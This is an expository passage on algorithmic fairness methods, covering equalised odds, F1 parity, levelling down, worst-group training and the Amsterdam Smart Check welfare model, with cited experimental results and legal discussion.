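Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how its scores become decisions. The method of Hardt and colleagues starts from each group's ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Equal opportunity requires only equal recall, so the developer can achieve it by choosing a separate threshold for each group. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, so both groups must be at the same point, and their curves may not meet at a useful one.

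The solution is to equalise the rates by making some decisions at random. Suppose the school model outputs only yes or no, with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in the high-need group, but 0.6 and 0.15 in the low-need group. The city could ignore the model for a randomly chosen 36 per cent of the high-need children and give grants to a random 24 per cent of those. The high-need group would then have a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.15, the same as the low-need group. A hundred more of its leavers would miss out and 25 more of its stayers would get a grant, while nothing would change for the low-need group.

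If the model gives scores, the city has more options. It can set two thresholds for a group, flag everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and flag people in between at random. The same limit still applies. A group's ROC curve, with straight lines bridging any dips, shows the highest recall that any use of the score can reach at a given false positive rate. A point shared by all groups can't lie above any of their curves, so the highest recall that equalised odds allows at each false positive rate is that of the lowest curve there. Only a better score for that group can raise it.

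Hardt and colleagues proved that a developer with the best possible score can derive the most accurate equalised-odds classifier from that score and group membership alone. Real scores are worse, so training with a constraint can do better. In a comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, post-processing reduced gaps until they were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the reductions approach did with equally small gaps.

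*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) extends post-processing to equalise precision and the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged people who are in fact positive. In its test on American credit scores, a positive case is someone who repays. The adjustment raised precision from 0.79 to 0.91 for Black applicants and left it at 0.91 for white applicants. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.882 to 0.868. But the false omission rate rose from 0.20 and 0.13 to 0.23 in both groups, so a larger share of the people refused in each group would have repaid. No simple score threshold could produce the adjusted decision rule for white applicants.

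### Why equal F1 is harder to train for

If each group has its own threshold, a developer can easily equalise F1 on a given dataset by moving the better-served group's threshold until its F1 drops to the other group's level. Training a single model to have equal F1 across groups is much harder because F1, unlike an error rate, isn't an average over individual examples.

If two models each have equal recall across groups, any random mixture of them does too. Equal F1 doesn't survive mixing. Below, a coin toss decides which of two models handles each child:

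| | High-need: flagged (correctly) | High-need F1 | Low-need: flagged (correctly) | Low-need F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 500 (400) | 0.80 | 100 (80) | 0.80 |
| Model 2 | 150 (130) | 0.40 | 400 (100) | 0.40 |
| Coin toss | 325 (265) | 0.64 | 250 (90) | 0.51 |

Neither model has a gap, but the mixture has a gap of 0.13. The set of acceptable models is therefore not convex, because a mixture of two acceptable models may be unacceptable. The reductions approach relies on mixing models, and it also requires the set of people each rate covers to be fixed in advance. Recall meets this second requirement because it covers the people who truly belong to the positive class, whatever the model predicts. Precision covers the people flagged, who change with every new model, so Agarwal and colleagues exclude predictive parity. F1 has the same problem because its denominator includes the number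 of people flagged.

The gap to control is a difference between two ratios:

2TP₁ / (2TP₁ + FP₁ + FN₁) − 2TP₂ / (2TP₂ + FP₂ + FN₂).

Maximising one F1 score is manageable because, at least as a function of the rates, it has no local maxima that aren't global. The difference between two groups' F1 scores can have them, and it has no simple convex substitute. The usual method replaces each error count with a smooth convex function that never underestimates it. But limiting the difference requires an upper bound on one group's F1 and a lower bound on the other's, and overestimated errors provide only the lower bound. The substitutes can also take values that no real rate could have, which makes the ratio meaningless.

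Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, tackled this by separating the ratios from the model. Suppose that the protected group's F1 may be at most 0.01 below that of everyone else. Since 1 − F1 = (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN), the constraint is a sum of two ratios:

F1(rest) + (1 − F1(protected)) ≤ 1.01.

For each ratio, the method introduces two slack variables, a for the numerator and b for the denominator. The constraint then applies to the sum of the a/b terms, while further constraints require a to be at least the real numerator and b at most the real denominator. Training becomes a game with three players, each of them an update rule:

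- The first adjusts the model, using smooth stand-ins for the error counts.
- The second adjusts the slack variables.
- The third raises the multiplier on any constraint that the other two are breaking, and lowers it where there is room to spare.

Only the first player uses stand-ins. The others work with the real rates, so a poor approximation does less damage.

For metrics that are convex functions of the rates, Narasimhan and colleagues proved that the game converges to a nearly optimal solution. The proof doesn't cover F1 parity, because F1 is a ratio a/b, which is not convex in a and b together. Without convexity, the best solution to the game may not be the best solution to the original problem, and the updates may never converge. A second algorithm uses the identity a/b = min over u of (u²b − 2u√(b − a) + 1), which is convex in a and b for a fixed u, and convex in u for fixed a and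 b. This makes each update easier but doesn't restore the guarantee. Narasimhan and colleagues describe both algorithms as heuristics.

### The F1-parity experiment of 2019

Narasimhan and colleagues tested both algorithms with linear models on six datasets. Each cell below shows overall F1 on the test data and, in brackets, how far the model broke the constraint. The first column of results is for an unconstrained model with its threshold tuned for overall F1. The other two are for the randomised classifiers the algorithms produced.

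| Task | Groups | No constraint | Slack variables | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | sex | 0.671 (0.11) | 0.618 (0.04) | 0.629 (0.06) |
| High-crime communities (Crime) | share of Black residents | 0.761 (0.07) | 0.735 (0.06) | 0.692 (0.12) |
| Passing the bar exam (Law) | race | 0.975 (0.09) | 0.927 (0.04) | 0.911 (0.01) |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | sex | 0.687 (0.05) | 0.655 (0.04) | 0.592 (0.02) |
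| Acceptable comments (Wiki) | comments with the word "gay" | 0.969 (0.17) | 0.838 (0.05) | 0.829 (0.02) |
| Matching business records | chains and other businesses | 0.783 (0.03) | 0.764 (−0.04) | 0.762 (−0.04) |

The printed formula for the violation is the protected group's F1 minus the rest's, minus 0.01. Its sign appears to be reversed, since the violation would grow as the model served the protected group better. The figures make sense if the two F1 scores are swapped, in which case the F1 gap on the Wiki task fell from 0.18 to 0.03.

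The algorithms usually reduced the violation, but they also lowered overall performance. On the Adult task, the second algorithm narrowed the gap by 0.03 but lowered overall F1 by almost 0.1. On the Crime task it increased the violation from 0.07 to 0.12, though this could be noise because the test set has only about 500 communities. The constraint is also one-sided, so the result on the business task, where the protected group went from 0.04 behind to 0.03 ahead, counts as full compliance.

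Much of the improvement depended on randomising. For the bar exam, the randomised classifier had a violation of 0.01, while the best single model from the second algorithm had a violation of 0.08, almost the same as with no constraint.

The Wiki result looks weaker when compared with a program that accepts every comment. Acceptable comments are the positive class, so that program would have an F1 above 0.829 if more than 71 per cent of comments are acceptable, which is very likely on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Differing base rates may also explain some of the original gap, if comments containing the word "gay" were toxic more often than others.

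Narasimhan and colleagues don't report F1 for each group, so their results don't show which group gained. If few comments in the Wiki task contain the word "gay", overall F1 is nearly the same as F1 for comments without the word, which therefore fell by about 0.14. The gap narrowed by 0.15, so F1 for comments with the word would have stayed at roughly 0.8.

### Fixing the target first

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use a simpler way to handle ratios. They fix a target value q for the metric, find the most accurate solution that keeps every group near q, and repeat this for a grid of values. For F1, the condition at a fixed q is

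2TP = q · (2TP + FP + FN),

which is linear in the error rates. Any mixture of two models that both have an F1 of 0.8 in a group also has an F1 of 0.8 there, so the trouble with the coin toss disappears. F1 isn't among the metrics that Jiang and Dobriban list, but it has the form their method needs. The method adjusts a finished model, so it avoids the difficulties of training but keeps the limits of post-processing, and it uses each person's group when making the decision.

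One experiment on COMPAS data limited the gaps between groups in recall, false positive rate, precision and the rate of positive decisions to at most 0.05. The average recall gap fell from 0.27 to 0.03 and the false positive gap from 0.19 to 0.05, while accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.61. An adjustment that used the test outcomes reached an accuracy of only 0.62, so the constraints themselves caused nearly all of the loss. The unconstrained gap in the false omission rate rose from 0.03 to 0.15.

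In an experiment on census income data with five groups, accuracy dropped from 0.78 to 0.57 when the gaps between groups in recall, precision and the false omission rate were held to about 0.1. The gap in false positive rates grew from 0.09 to 0.57.

### Constraints that fail on new data

A constraint limits the gap among the people in the training data, which is only an estimate of the gap in the population. Training makes this estimate too low, because it searches many models for one with a small measured gap, and some models have small measured gaps by chance. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the uncertainty typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples in each combination of group and outcome. For equal recall in the school example, the uncertainty depends most on the 100 low-need leavers, and the city would need 400 of them to halve it.

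A large neural network can memorise its training data, which gives it a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. The gaps in error rates and F1 are then zero in training, so the constraint has no effect, however unequal the errors are on new people.

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the gaps between men and women in COMPAS data differed between training and test sets. The gaps were larger on the test data, especially when there were few training examples. Some fairness methods reduced this difference slightly, but others increased it, in some cases to twice that of ordinary training. For equal rates of positive decisions, they also derived an upper limit on the difference, which depends on the group sizes n₁ and n₂ through the term 1/(n₁ + 2) + 1/(n₂ + 2). With 1,000 people, this term is about five times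 as large for groups of 950 and 50 as for two groups of 500.

One remedy is to enforce parity on data held back from training. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides a toolkit that does this for any measure based on the four counts in the confusion matrix, including F1. Another, *FIFA* (2022), changes the training loss so that the reductions approach generalises better. Holding data back helps because the model can't have memorised them, but it leaves fewer members of small groups to learn from, and a gap measured on the held-back data is still noisy. Jiang and Dobriban set aside 35 per cent of their data for the adjustment. Even so, the average precision gap on COMPAS test data was 0.07, above the tolerance of 0.05, though they counted this as success because it was within two standard deviations. In the 2019 experiment, the business task was the only one of the six in which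 any model met the F1 constraint on test data.

### Group membership and the law

Separate thresholds raise a legal problem, at least in the United States. Two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race or sex, which American law calls disparate treatment. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act has explicitly forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Public bodies that classify people by race must also pass the strictest test in constitutional law. A lottery applied to only one racial group would face the same objection.

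The usual reply is to use group membership in training but not in decisions. Of the methods Agarwal and colleagues compared, only post-processing requires a person's group at the time of the decision. A model trained under a constraint can apply the same rule to everyone. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this approach some support. The court ruled against New Haven for discarding a promotion test after seeing the results by race, but it added that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to all races. A developer who settles on a model before it scores any applicants can argue that training under a constraint is test design.

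It is less clear how much accuracy this loses. Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the person's group as an input in their experiments, so their results don't show how well a model would do without it. There is also an objection in principle that such a model does indirectly what separate thresholds do openly. Hardt and colleagues note that other features can often reveal a person's group. A constrained model without race as an input can therefore still favour features that are more common in one race. This is less precise than using separate thresholds, since it helps people outside the group who have those features and misses members who don't. If the legal objection is to classifying individuals by race, such a model may be acceptable, but if it is to the aim of changing results by race, the model is open to the same challenge as the thresholds.

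Hellman argues that American law allows some use of race to improve accuracy. This supports including race as a model input, but gives much less support to separate racial thresholds that reduce accuracy to achieve parity.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a difference of less than 0.1 in rates of positive decisions as broadly acceptable, but describes this as a research convention and not a binding legal standard, so meeting it doesn't settle whether a model is lawful. Some organisations don't know which group people belong to even in their training data, a case that Agarwal and colleagues left as an open problem.

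## Does parity training help the worse-served group?

In the school example, the model has the same error rates in both groups, but its F1 is 0.842 in the high-need group and 0.593 in the low-need group. The city can close this gap by improving the model for the low-need group, cutting false positives there from 90 to 10. It can also close it by making the model worse for the high-need group, raising false positives there from 50 to 450.

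| | False positives, high-need | False positives, low-need | F1, high-need | F1, low-need | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 90 | 0.842 | 0.593 | 0.25 |
| Better for low-need children | 50 | 10 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0 |
| Worse for high-need children | 450 | 90 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0 |

Both changes do equally well on any metric that measures only the gap. The harmful one is much easier, because anyone can add 400 wrongful flags by choosing children at random, whereas removing 80 without missing more leavers takes a better model. In the school example, the extra flags waste grant money. In a fraud model with the same counts, they would put 400 honest people under investigation without reducing wrongful investigations in the other group.

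### Why equality and accuracy together lead to levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down, or closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group, is a predictable result of asking for equality and accuracy together. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Its developers start by changing borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk". More healthy people then have needless scans, but the program also finds more cancers, and a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless scan. Eventually, further changes would cause too many false alarms, but some of the gap remains. The developers can still close it by changing borderline white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which misses more cancers in white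 patients and helps no Black patients.

Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the parity constraint. Suppose people's risks are spread evenly around a threshold chosen for accuracy. Moving the threshold slightly loses little accuracy, because it changes decisions only for people about whom the model is nearly undecided. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. For two groups of similar size and risk, moving both thresholds halfway therefore loses about half as much accuracy as moving one threshold the whole way. The most accurate way to reach parity lowers the better-served group's recall, even if the other group could have reached the same level.

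Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of the Fairlearn library, which predicts high incomes from American census records, with constraints on positive decisions, recall and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the constrained figure rose for one sex and fell for the other. The same happened with an example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit that reweights German credit records. The worse-served sex did gain in these runs, so they are not pure levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that the results don't show whether the other sex's loss was necessary. The usual fairness report would have hidden that loss, since it gives the gap between groups and not the result for each group.

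Lower recall in one group can help another only if the groups share a limited supply. If a clinic can scan only 1,000 people, a scan withheld from one patient is available to another, so lower recall in one group can allow higher recall in the other. But missing a cancer in one group does nothing for the other if the clinic can scan everyone the program flags.

### When every group gets worse

Image classifiers have shown a more extreme pattern. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as eyeglasses. They compared people labelled male with everyone else. On average across 13 attributes, every existing method they tried lowered accuracy for both groups, compared with the same model without it. All but one also lowered recall, the rate that equal opportunity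 is meant to equalise.

Because a large network can memorise its training photographs, the fairness constraints had almost nothing to correct, but the methods still narrowed the gap on new photographs. Zietlow and colleagues point out that random guessing has the same error rates in every group, so anything that moves a model closer to random guessing will tend to narrow the gap. Noise in the training updates, unsuitable synthetic photographs or stopping the training early could all do this. They did not establish which of these affected each method, but the fall in accuracy for both groups fits the explanation.

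### Gains and losses in tabular data

Models trained on tables of records, such as loan applications, usually can't memorise their data so completely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 44 tasks built from five datasets about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care. In 32 of the tasks there were two groups, which they called privileged and unprivileged. They ran each method 20 times per task and counted only statistically significant changes. For these tasks, the 256 combinations of method and task came out as follows:

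| | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, unprivileged group | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| False positive rate, unprivileged group | 156 | 93 | 7 |
| Recall, privileged group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| False positive rate, privileged group | 17 | 122 | 117 |

The unprivileged group's recall rose in 55 per cent of cases, and the privileged group's fell in 51 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those for image models because of memorisation. Their own models still made errors on about 9 per cent of the training data, so the methods could still change error rates in training, and those changes carried over to the test data.

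The unprivileged group's false positive rate rose along with its recall, so its gain is less clear than the recall alone suggests. The model may be giving the group more positive decisions, both correct and incorrect, without distinguishing any better between its members. Chen and colleagues count the extra false positives as a benefit because a positive decision was the favourable outcome in these tasks. That is reasonable for some decisions, but a person who gets a loan they can't repay may end up worse off.

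They describe the pattern as zero-sum, and the averages for some methods fit that description. For example, reweighting raised average recall from 0.605 to 0.661 in the unprivileged group and lowered it from 0.704 to 0.646 in the privileged group. But another of their experiments suggests that much of the privileged group's loss was avoidable. It used MirrorFair, which combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on an altered copy. When they applied MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group, that group did about as well as when it was applied to both, and the privileged group kept its original decisions. Accuracy was statistically unchanged in 28 of the 32 tasks, better in two and worse in two.

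This version was less fair by the usual parity metrics. The gap in positive decisions was significantly larger than with the full method in 16 tasks, and the gap in recall was larger in seven. Its real drawback was that it needed more resources, because it raised the share of people receiving a positive decision by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3. A lender with a fixed budget might be unable to afford the extra loans, but a court deciding whom to release faces no such limit. Using a different procedure for each group also raises the legal problem of disparate treatment.

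### Threshold optimisation on census records

Levelling down can also happen with tabular data. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used four tasks from American census surveys to test the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets group thresholds to reach equalised odds. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the population and for whichever combination of race and sex the model served worst.

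Plain accuracy may exaggerate the damage, because a model can score well on it by favouring the more common outcome. Tomar therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate. Balanced accuracy still fell, but by less than plain accuracy, dropping 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served combination.

The worst-served group may change after the adjustment, so Tomar also tracked each combination of race and sex separately. The group that lost the most accuracy typically lost 7.6 points more than the population as a whole, but retraining an ordinary model with a different random seed produced a difference of 5.6 points on the same measure. For balanced accuracy, the difference was 5.6 points with the method and 6.2 with reseeding alone. The evidence therefore points to a broad loss rather than one concentrated on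 a single group, as one would expect from a method that can't give any group a better balance of errors than the group with the lowest ROC curve.

In Chen and colleagues' study, the same kind of post-processing did much less harm. It raised average recall for the unprivileged group from 0.605 to 0.631, although that group's false positive rate also rose, from 0.229 to 0.287. One likely reason is that they compared only two groups at a time in these tasks. Tomar's data had many more racial categories, and each extra group adds another curve that might be the lowest.

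An auditor who required accuracy within one point of the ordinary model would have caught most of the damage. Only 1.7 per cent of the cases in which the method narrowed a race or sex gap met that requirement. Among the 256 cases that did, 62 per cent had a wider gap across combinations of race and sex, or lower accuracy for the worst-served combination. Retraining an ordinary model with a new random seed had the same effect in 55 per cent of cases, and the difference is within the margin of error. The 13.3-point loss therefore shows the risk of choosing models by their parity gap alone, and doesn't describe what a careful audit would recommend.

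### From FairLex to NH-Fair

The clearest examples for F1 come from FairLex, the 2022 legal benchmark. Besides the European human rights cases, it contains US Supreme Court cases to sort by topic, Swiss appeals to classify as approved or dismissed, and Chinese criminal cases to sort by severity. Chalkidis and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives and recorded macro-F1 for each group. One only balanced the number of training examples from each group. Adversarial removal penalised the model if a second model could guess a case's group from its internal representation. IRM and V-REx penalised differences between groups, and Group DRO gave more weight to groups with higher losses.

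None of the five consistently reduced the disparities. Three results show how differently a smaller gap can come about. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training and then for the alternative, and the spread is the standard deviation of macro-F1 across groups:

| Cases and groups | Alternative | Spread | Average macro-F1 | Worst group's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss appeals, by language | Group DRO | 0.021 → 0.006 | 0.678 → 0.705 | 0.650 → 0.699 |
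| Swiss appeals, by area of law | Group DRO | 0.096 → 0.056 | 0.694 → 0.575 | 0.569 → 0.526 |
| US Supreme Court, by liberal or conservative decision | Adversarial removal | 0.016 → 0.008 | 0.781 → 0.410 | 0.766 → 0.403 |

The spread fell in all three cases, but the worst-served group gained only in the first. In the third, adversarial removal halved the disparity by nearly halving the model's performance. Group DRO raised the worst group's macro-F1 in four of the ten ways of grouping the cases and lowered it in six.

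FairLex used small language models, and later methods and better tuning might have solved the problem since. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this for images in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, using a benchmark called NH-Fair that covers seven datasets: four of people (including CelebA), two of skin conditions and one of birds. They tuned an ordinary model carefully for each dataset, because a poor baseline makes any alternative look good, and then tuned each fairness method too.

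For each method, Tan and colleagues compared both groups' results with those of the ordinary model. They used accuracy for most datasets and AUC for the two medical ones. The last row adds up their test results for the 11 methods designed to help particular groups, one of which could not handle one dataset:

| Method | Neither group lost | Worse-served gained, better-served lost | Both lost | Worse-served lost, better-served gained |
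|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All 11 group methods | 19 | 9 | 36 | 12 |

The worse-served group did worse with parity training in 48 of the 76 cases. Many of the losses were small and some may be noise, so the count is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. A parity score can also improve while accuracy falls for both groups. On CelebA, GapReg, which adds a penalty on the gap between groups to the training loss, raised the equalised-odds score from 82 to 94 out of 100, but accuracy fell from 83.8 to 83.2 per cent for the worse-served sex and from about 90.5 to 89.1 per cent for the other.

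RandAugment, the only method that never harmed either group, wasn't designed for fairness. It applies random changes, such as rotations, to the training images to make them more varied. The accuracy gap between groups widened on five of the seven datasets, although Tan and colleagues credit RandAugment with improving parity. On FairFace, a dataset of face images, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 67.7 per cent for the worse-served sex and from about 67.2 to 69.1 per cent for the other. A developer who selected models by the accuracy gap would have rejected the RandAugment model, even though it was more accurate for both sexes.

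### Could equality be worth the cost?

Some egalitarians would defend levelling down. Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so they would say that a screening program that finds 60 per cent of cancers in both groups is better in one respect than one that finds 80 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other, even though it is better for nobody. The usual objection is that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for someone.

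Philosophers still disagree about this, but the strict egalitarian's premise is not enough to justify a parity target. If each group has 100 cancers, levelling down leaves 20 more people undiagnosed, so equality would have to be worth more than those 20 diagnoses. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value welfare as well as equality, and few of them would accept that trade. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, argue that the principle of equality itself gives us reason to prefer states in which everyone is better off. If so, even a committed egalitarian has a reason to prefer equality at 80 per cent to equality at 60 per cent.

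A more practical defence is that levelling down can do good later. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the courts had decided whether the state's marriage law was valid. The suspension was meant to hasten marriage for same-sex couples, and many gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them, and the Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. Both places treated everyone equally by taking something away, but Benton County did so openly and temporarily, in order to extend the benefit to people who lacked it.

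Parity training rarely resembles the Benton County case. Patients don't know that a developer has lowered the program's recall for their group, nobody has promised to restore it, and the lower recall doesn't harm the people who could collect better data. Lending is a partial exception, because worse predictions about the majority cost the lender money and may push it to learn more about the minority. Even there, some of the harm falls on creditworthy applicants from the majority.

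The case for equality is stronger when people compete for the same thing. If an employer has 100 jobs and its model recognises qualified men more reliably than qualified women, some women miss out on jobs because of the men's advantage. Reducing that advantage means more women are hired. But this is redistribution rather than levelling down, because the worse-served group gains.

### Training for the worst-served group

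One remedy is to ignore the gap and minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

minimise over models h: the largest L_g(h) among the groups g.

Group DRO does this by changing the groups' weights during training. After each batch, it multiplies each group's weight by e raised to the power of that group's average loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 and 0.8. After one step, their weights are 0.43 and 0.57. If the losses stayed the same, the weights after five steps would be 0.18 and 0.82, so mistakes in the worse-served group would dominate training until its loss fell.

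Harming the better-served group never improves the worst-group objective, but it doesn't always worsen it either. Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) give an artificial example with four groups in *What is Fair?*. The model does no better than chance on two of the groups at any threshold, while its accuracy on the other two improves as the threshold rises. Parity is best at a threshold of 4, where all four groups are at chance, but the two predictable groups reach their best accuracy at a threshold of 9. The worst group's accuracy is the same at both thresholds, so the worst-group objective gives no reason to choose 9 over 4.

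The objective also depends on the measure. Worst-group recall is useless by itself, because a program that flags everybody has perfect recall in every group. In the school example, training on worst-group F1 would concentrate on the low-need group, because its low base rate gives it the lower F1 even though the error rates are equal.

Group DRO has a mixed record. In NH-Fair, it raised the worst group's result on only two of the seven datasets. Memorisation may be part of the reason. When a model memorises its training data, its training losses fall close to zero and no longer show which group will do worst on new data, but losses on held-out data would still show this.

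### Staying on the Pareto frontier

A model is Pareto-efficient if no other available model would serve one group better without serving another worse. The set of such models is the Pareto frontier. Balashankar and colleagues illustrate it with an artificial dataset and a model that has a single threshold:

| Choice of threshold | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Best for group A | 0.83 | 0.55 |
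| Best for group B | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Equal accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Their Pareto-efficient choice | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Requiring equal accuracy lowers accuracy for both groups. The threshold that is best for group A is efficient, but it leaves group B barely above chance. Balashankar and colleagues therefore measure how far each group falls short of its own best accuracy, as 1 − (accuracy / best accuracy), and look for a model in which these shortfalls are small and similar. The one they choose has shortfalls of 14 per cent for group A and 18 per cent for group B, compared with 28 and 22 per cent under equal accuracy. On three real datasets, they report higher accuracy for each group than with methods that enforce equality.

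However, measuring a group against its own best result can make neglect look acceptable. Balashankar and colleagues cite a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients in which several recorded symptoms predicted heart attacks in white men, but none did in white women. A model that did no better than chance for white women would have no shortfall, because no model could do better with those records.

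Another way to stay on the frontier is to minimise a weighted average of the groups' losses, as Tanji and colleagues do. Ordinary training already does this, with each group's weight equal to its share of the data. If the groups' losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, changing the group weights can produce every efficient model, or one arbitrarily close to it. Neural networks don't meet that condition. The frontier also describes training losses for one kind of model and one dataset, so an efficient model may still leave room for improvement on new people. RandAugment improved both groups' results in NH-Fair by changing the training data rather than the balance between the groups.

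### No-harm rules and minimum rates

A no-harm rule requires that no group's expected loss be higher under a new model than under the ordinary one. Tan and colleagues apply it when choosing among trained models. They first look for models that improve both groups' results, and among those choose the one with the smallest gap between the groups. They consider a model that helps the worse-served group but harms the other only if no model improves both.

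A no-harm rule prevents levelling down on the data used for the comparison, but may not do so on other data. DFR, a method that retrains only the last layer of a network, passed the no-harm test on the validation data for all seven datasets, but on the test data for only two. The rule also assumes that each group is owed at least what the ordinary model gives it. If a clinic has a fixed number of scans and the ordinary model gave too many of them to white patients, the rule could block a fairer division.

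Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. Suppose recall is 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in another. An equal-recall constraint might bring both to 0.75, whereas a minimum of 0.8 would raise the second group to 0.8 and leave the first at 0.9, with a gap of 0.1 remaining. The developer would look for the most accurate model that meets the minimum.

Raising recall with the same scores means more false positives, and flagging everyone satisfies any minimum for recall. A developer therefore also needs a limit on false positives, and for some groups there may be no threshold that satisfies both. Choosing a minimum is harder than asking for a gap of zero, but it forces an organisation to state how many missed cancers or needless investigations it will accept.

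### Better models and more data

If a network has memorised its training data, most of the remaining gap between groups comes from differences in how well it generalises to new members of each group. Zietlow and colleagues therefore tried to make the training data more varied by using an image generator to blend each photograph with similar ones that shared its label. With 10,000 original photographs and two groups, an adaptive version that kept adding images from the worst-served group raised that group's accuracy from 85.7 to 85.9 per cent, but the recall gap widened from 23 to 25 points.

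The benefit was much larger in a test on about 160,000 photographs that grouped people by both sex and true label. Accuracy in each of these four groups is either recall or the true negative rate for one sex. Adding images for the worst group raised its accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent and cut the recall gap between the sexes from 22 to 12 points, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent. Adding images without targeting the worst group raised that group's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

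Bigger models can be more accurate for the worse-served group and still widen the gap between groups. Tan and colleagues tested four families of models from 2024 and 2025 that answer questions about images. In every family, the largest model was more accurate than the smallest for the worse-served group, on average across the datasets. But the gap widened in two families, from 3.9 to 7.3 points in LLaVA-1.6 and from 2.9 to 3.4 in Qwen2.5-VL. The middle-sized Qwen model was also less accurate for the worse-served group than the smallest one. For models trained on a single task, the starting weights and the optimiser (the rule for updating the network) mattered more than the network's depth.

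Outside a benchmark, developers can collect real data instead of generating it. Zietlow and colleagues recommend testing on held-out data, gathering more examples from the worst-served group, and repeating. This works when the group's errors come from too few or too similar examples. In the emergency study, none of the symptoms doctors recorded predicted heart attacks in white women, so more examples would have helped them only if doctors had also recorded other information.

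## Does parity reached in testing last in use?

A model can pass a fairness test on past cases and then fail it on new ones. This happened in Amsterdam in 2023 with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The city retrained it until that difference had almost disappeared, but when the new version screened real applicants, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead.

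### What the city built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would examine fewer applications and reject a larger share of them.

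The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, number of registered addresses and previous benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity, such as postcodes. The model combined the features into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer then checked whether the flag was justified, and a person always made the final decision.

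The training data were 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had misjudged one group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same.

As its fairness target, the city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person concerned, so this burden should fall evenly. It rejected equal precision because precision seemed to be more about the model's efficiency than its effect on vulnerable groups. The chosen measure is also practical, since calculating it only requires checking the people who were flagged. But it depends on the base rate as well as the false positive rate:

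wrongly flagged share = FP / all = (1 − π) · FPR.

If two groups have different base rates, equalising this share gives the group with the higher base rate a higher false positive rate. Applicants in that group who have done nothing wrong are then more likely to be flagged than those in the other group, even though the model meets the city's target.

### The first model had a higher F1 for non-Dutch applicants

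The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows below for the original model. The other rows are calculated from those figures.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.47 |
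| Recall | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| F1, with "worth investigating" as the positive class | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

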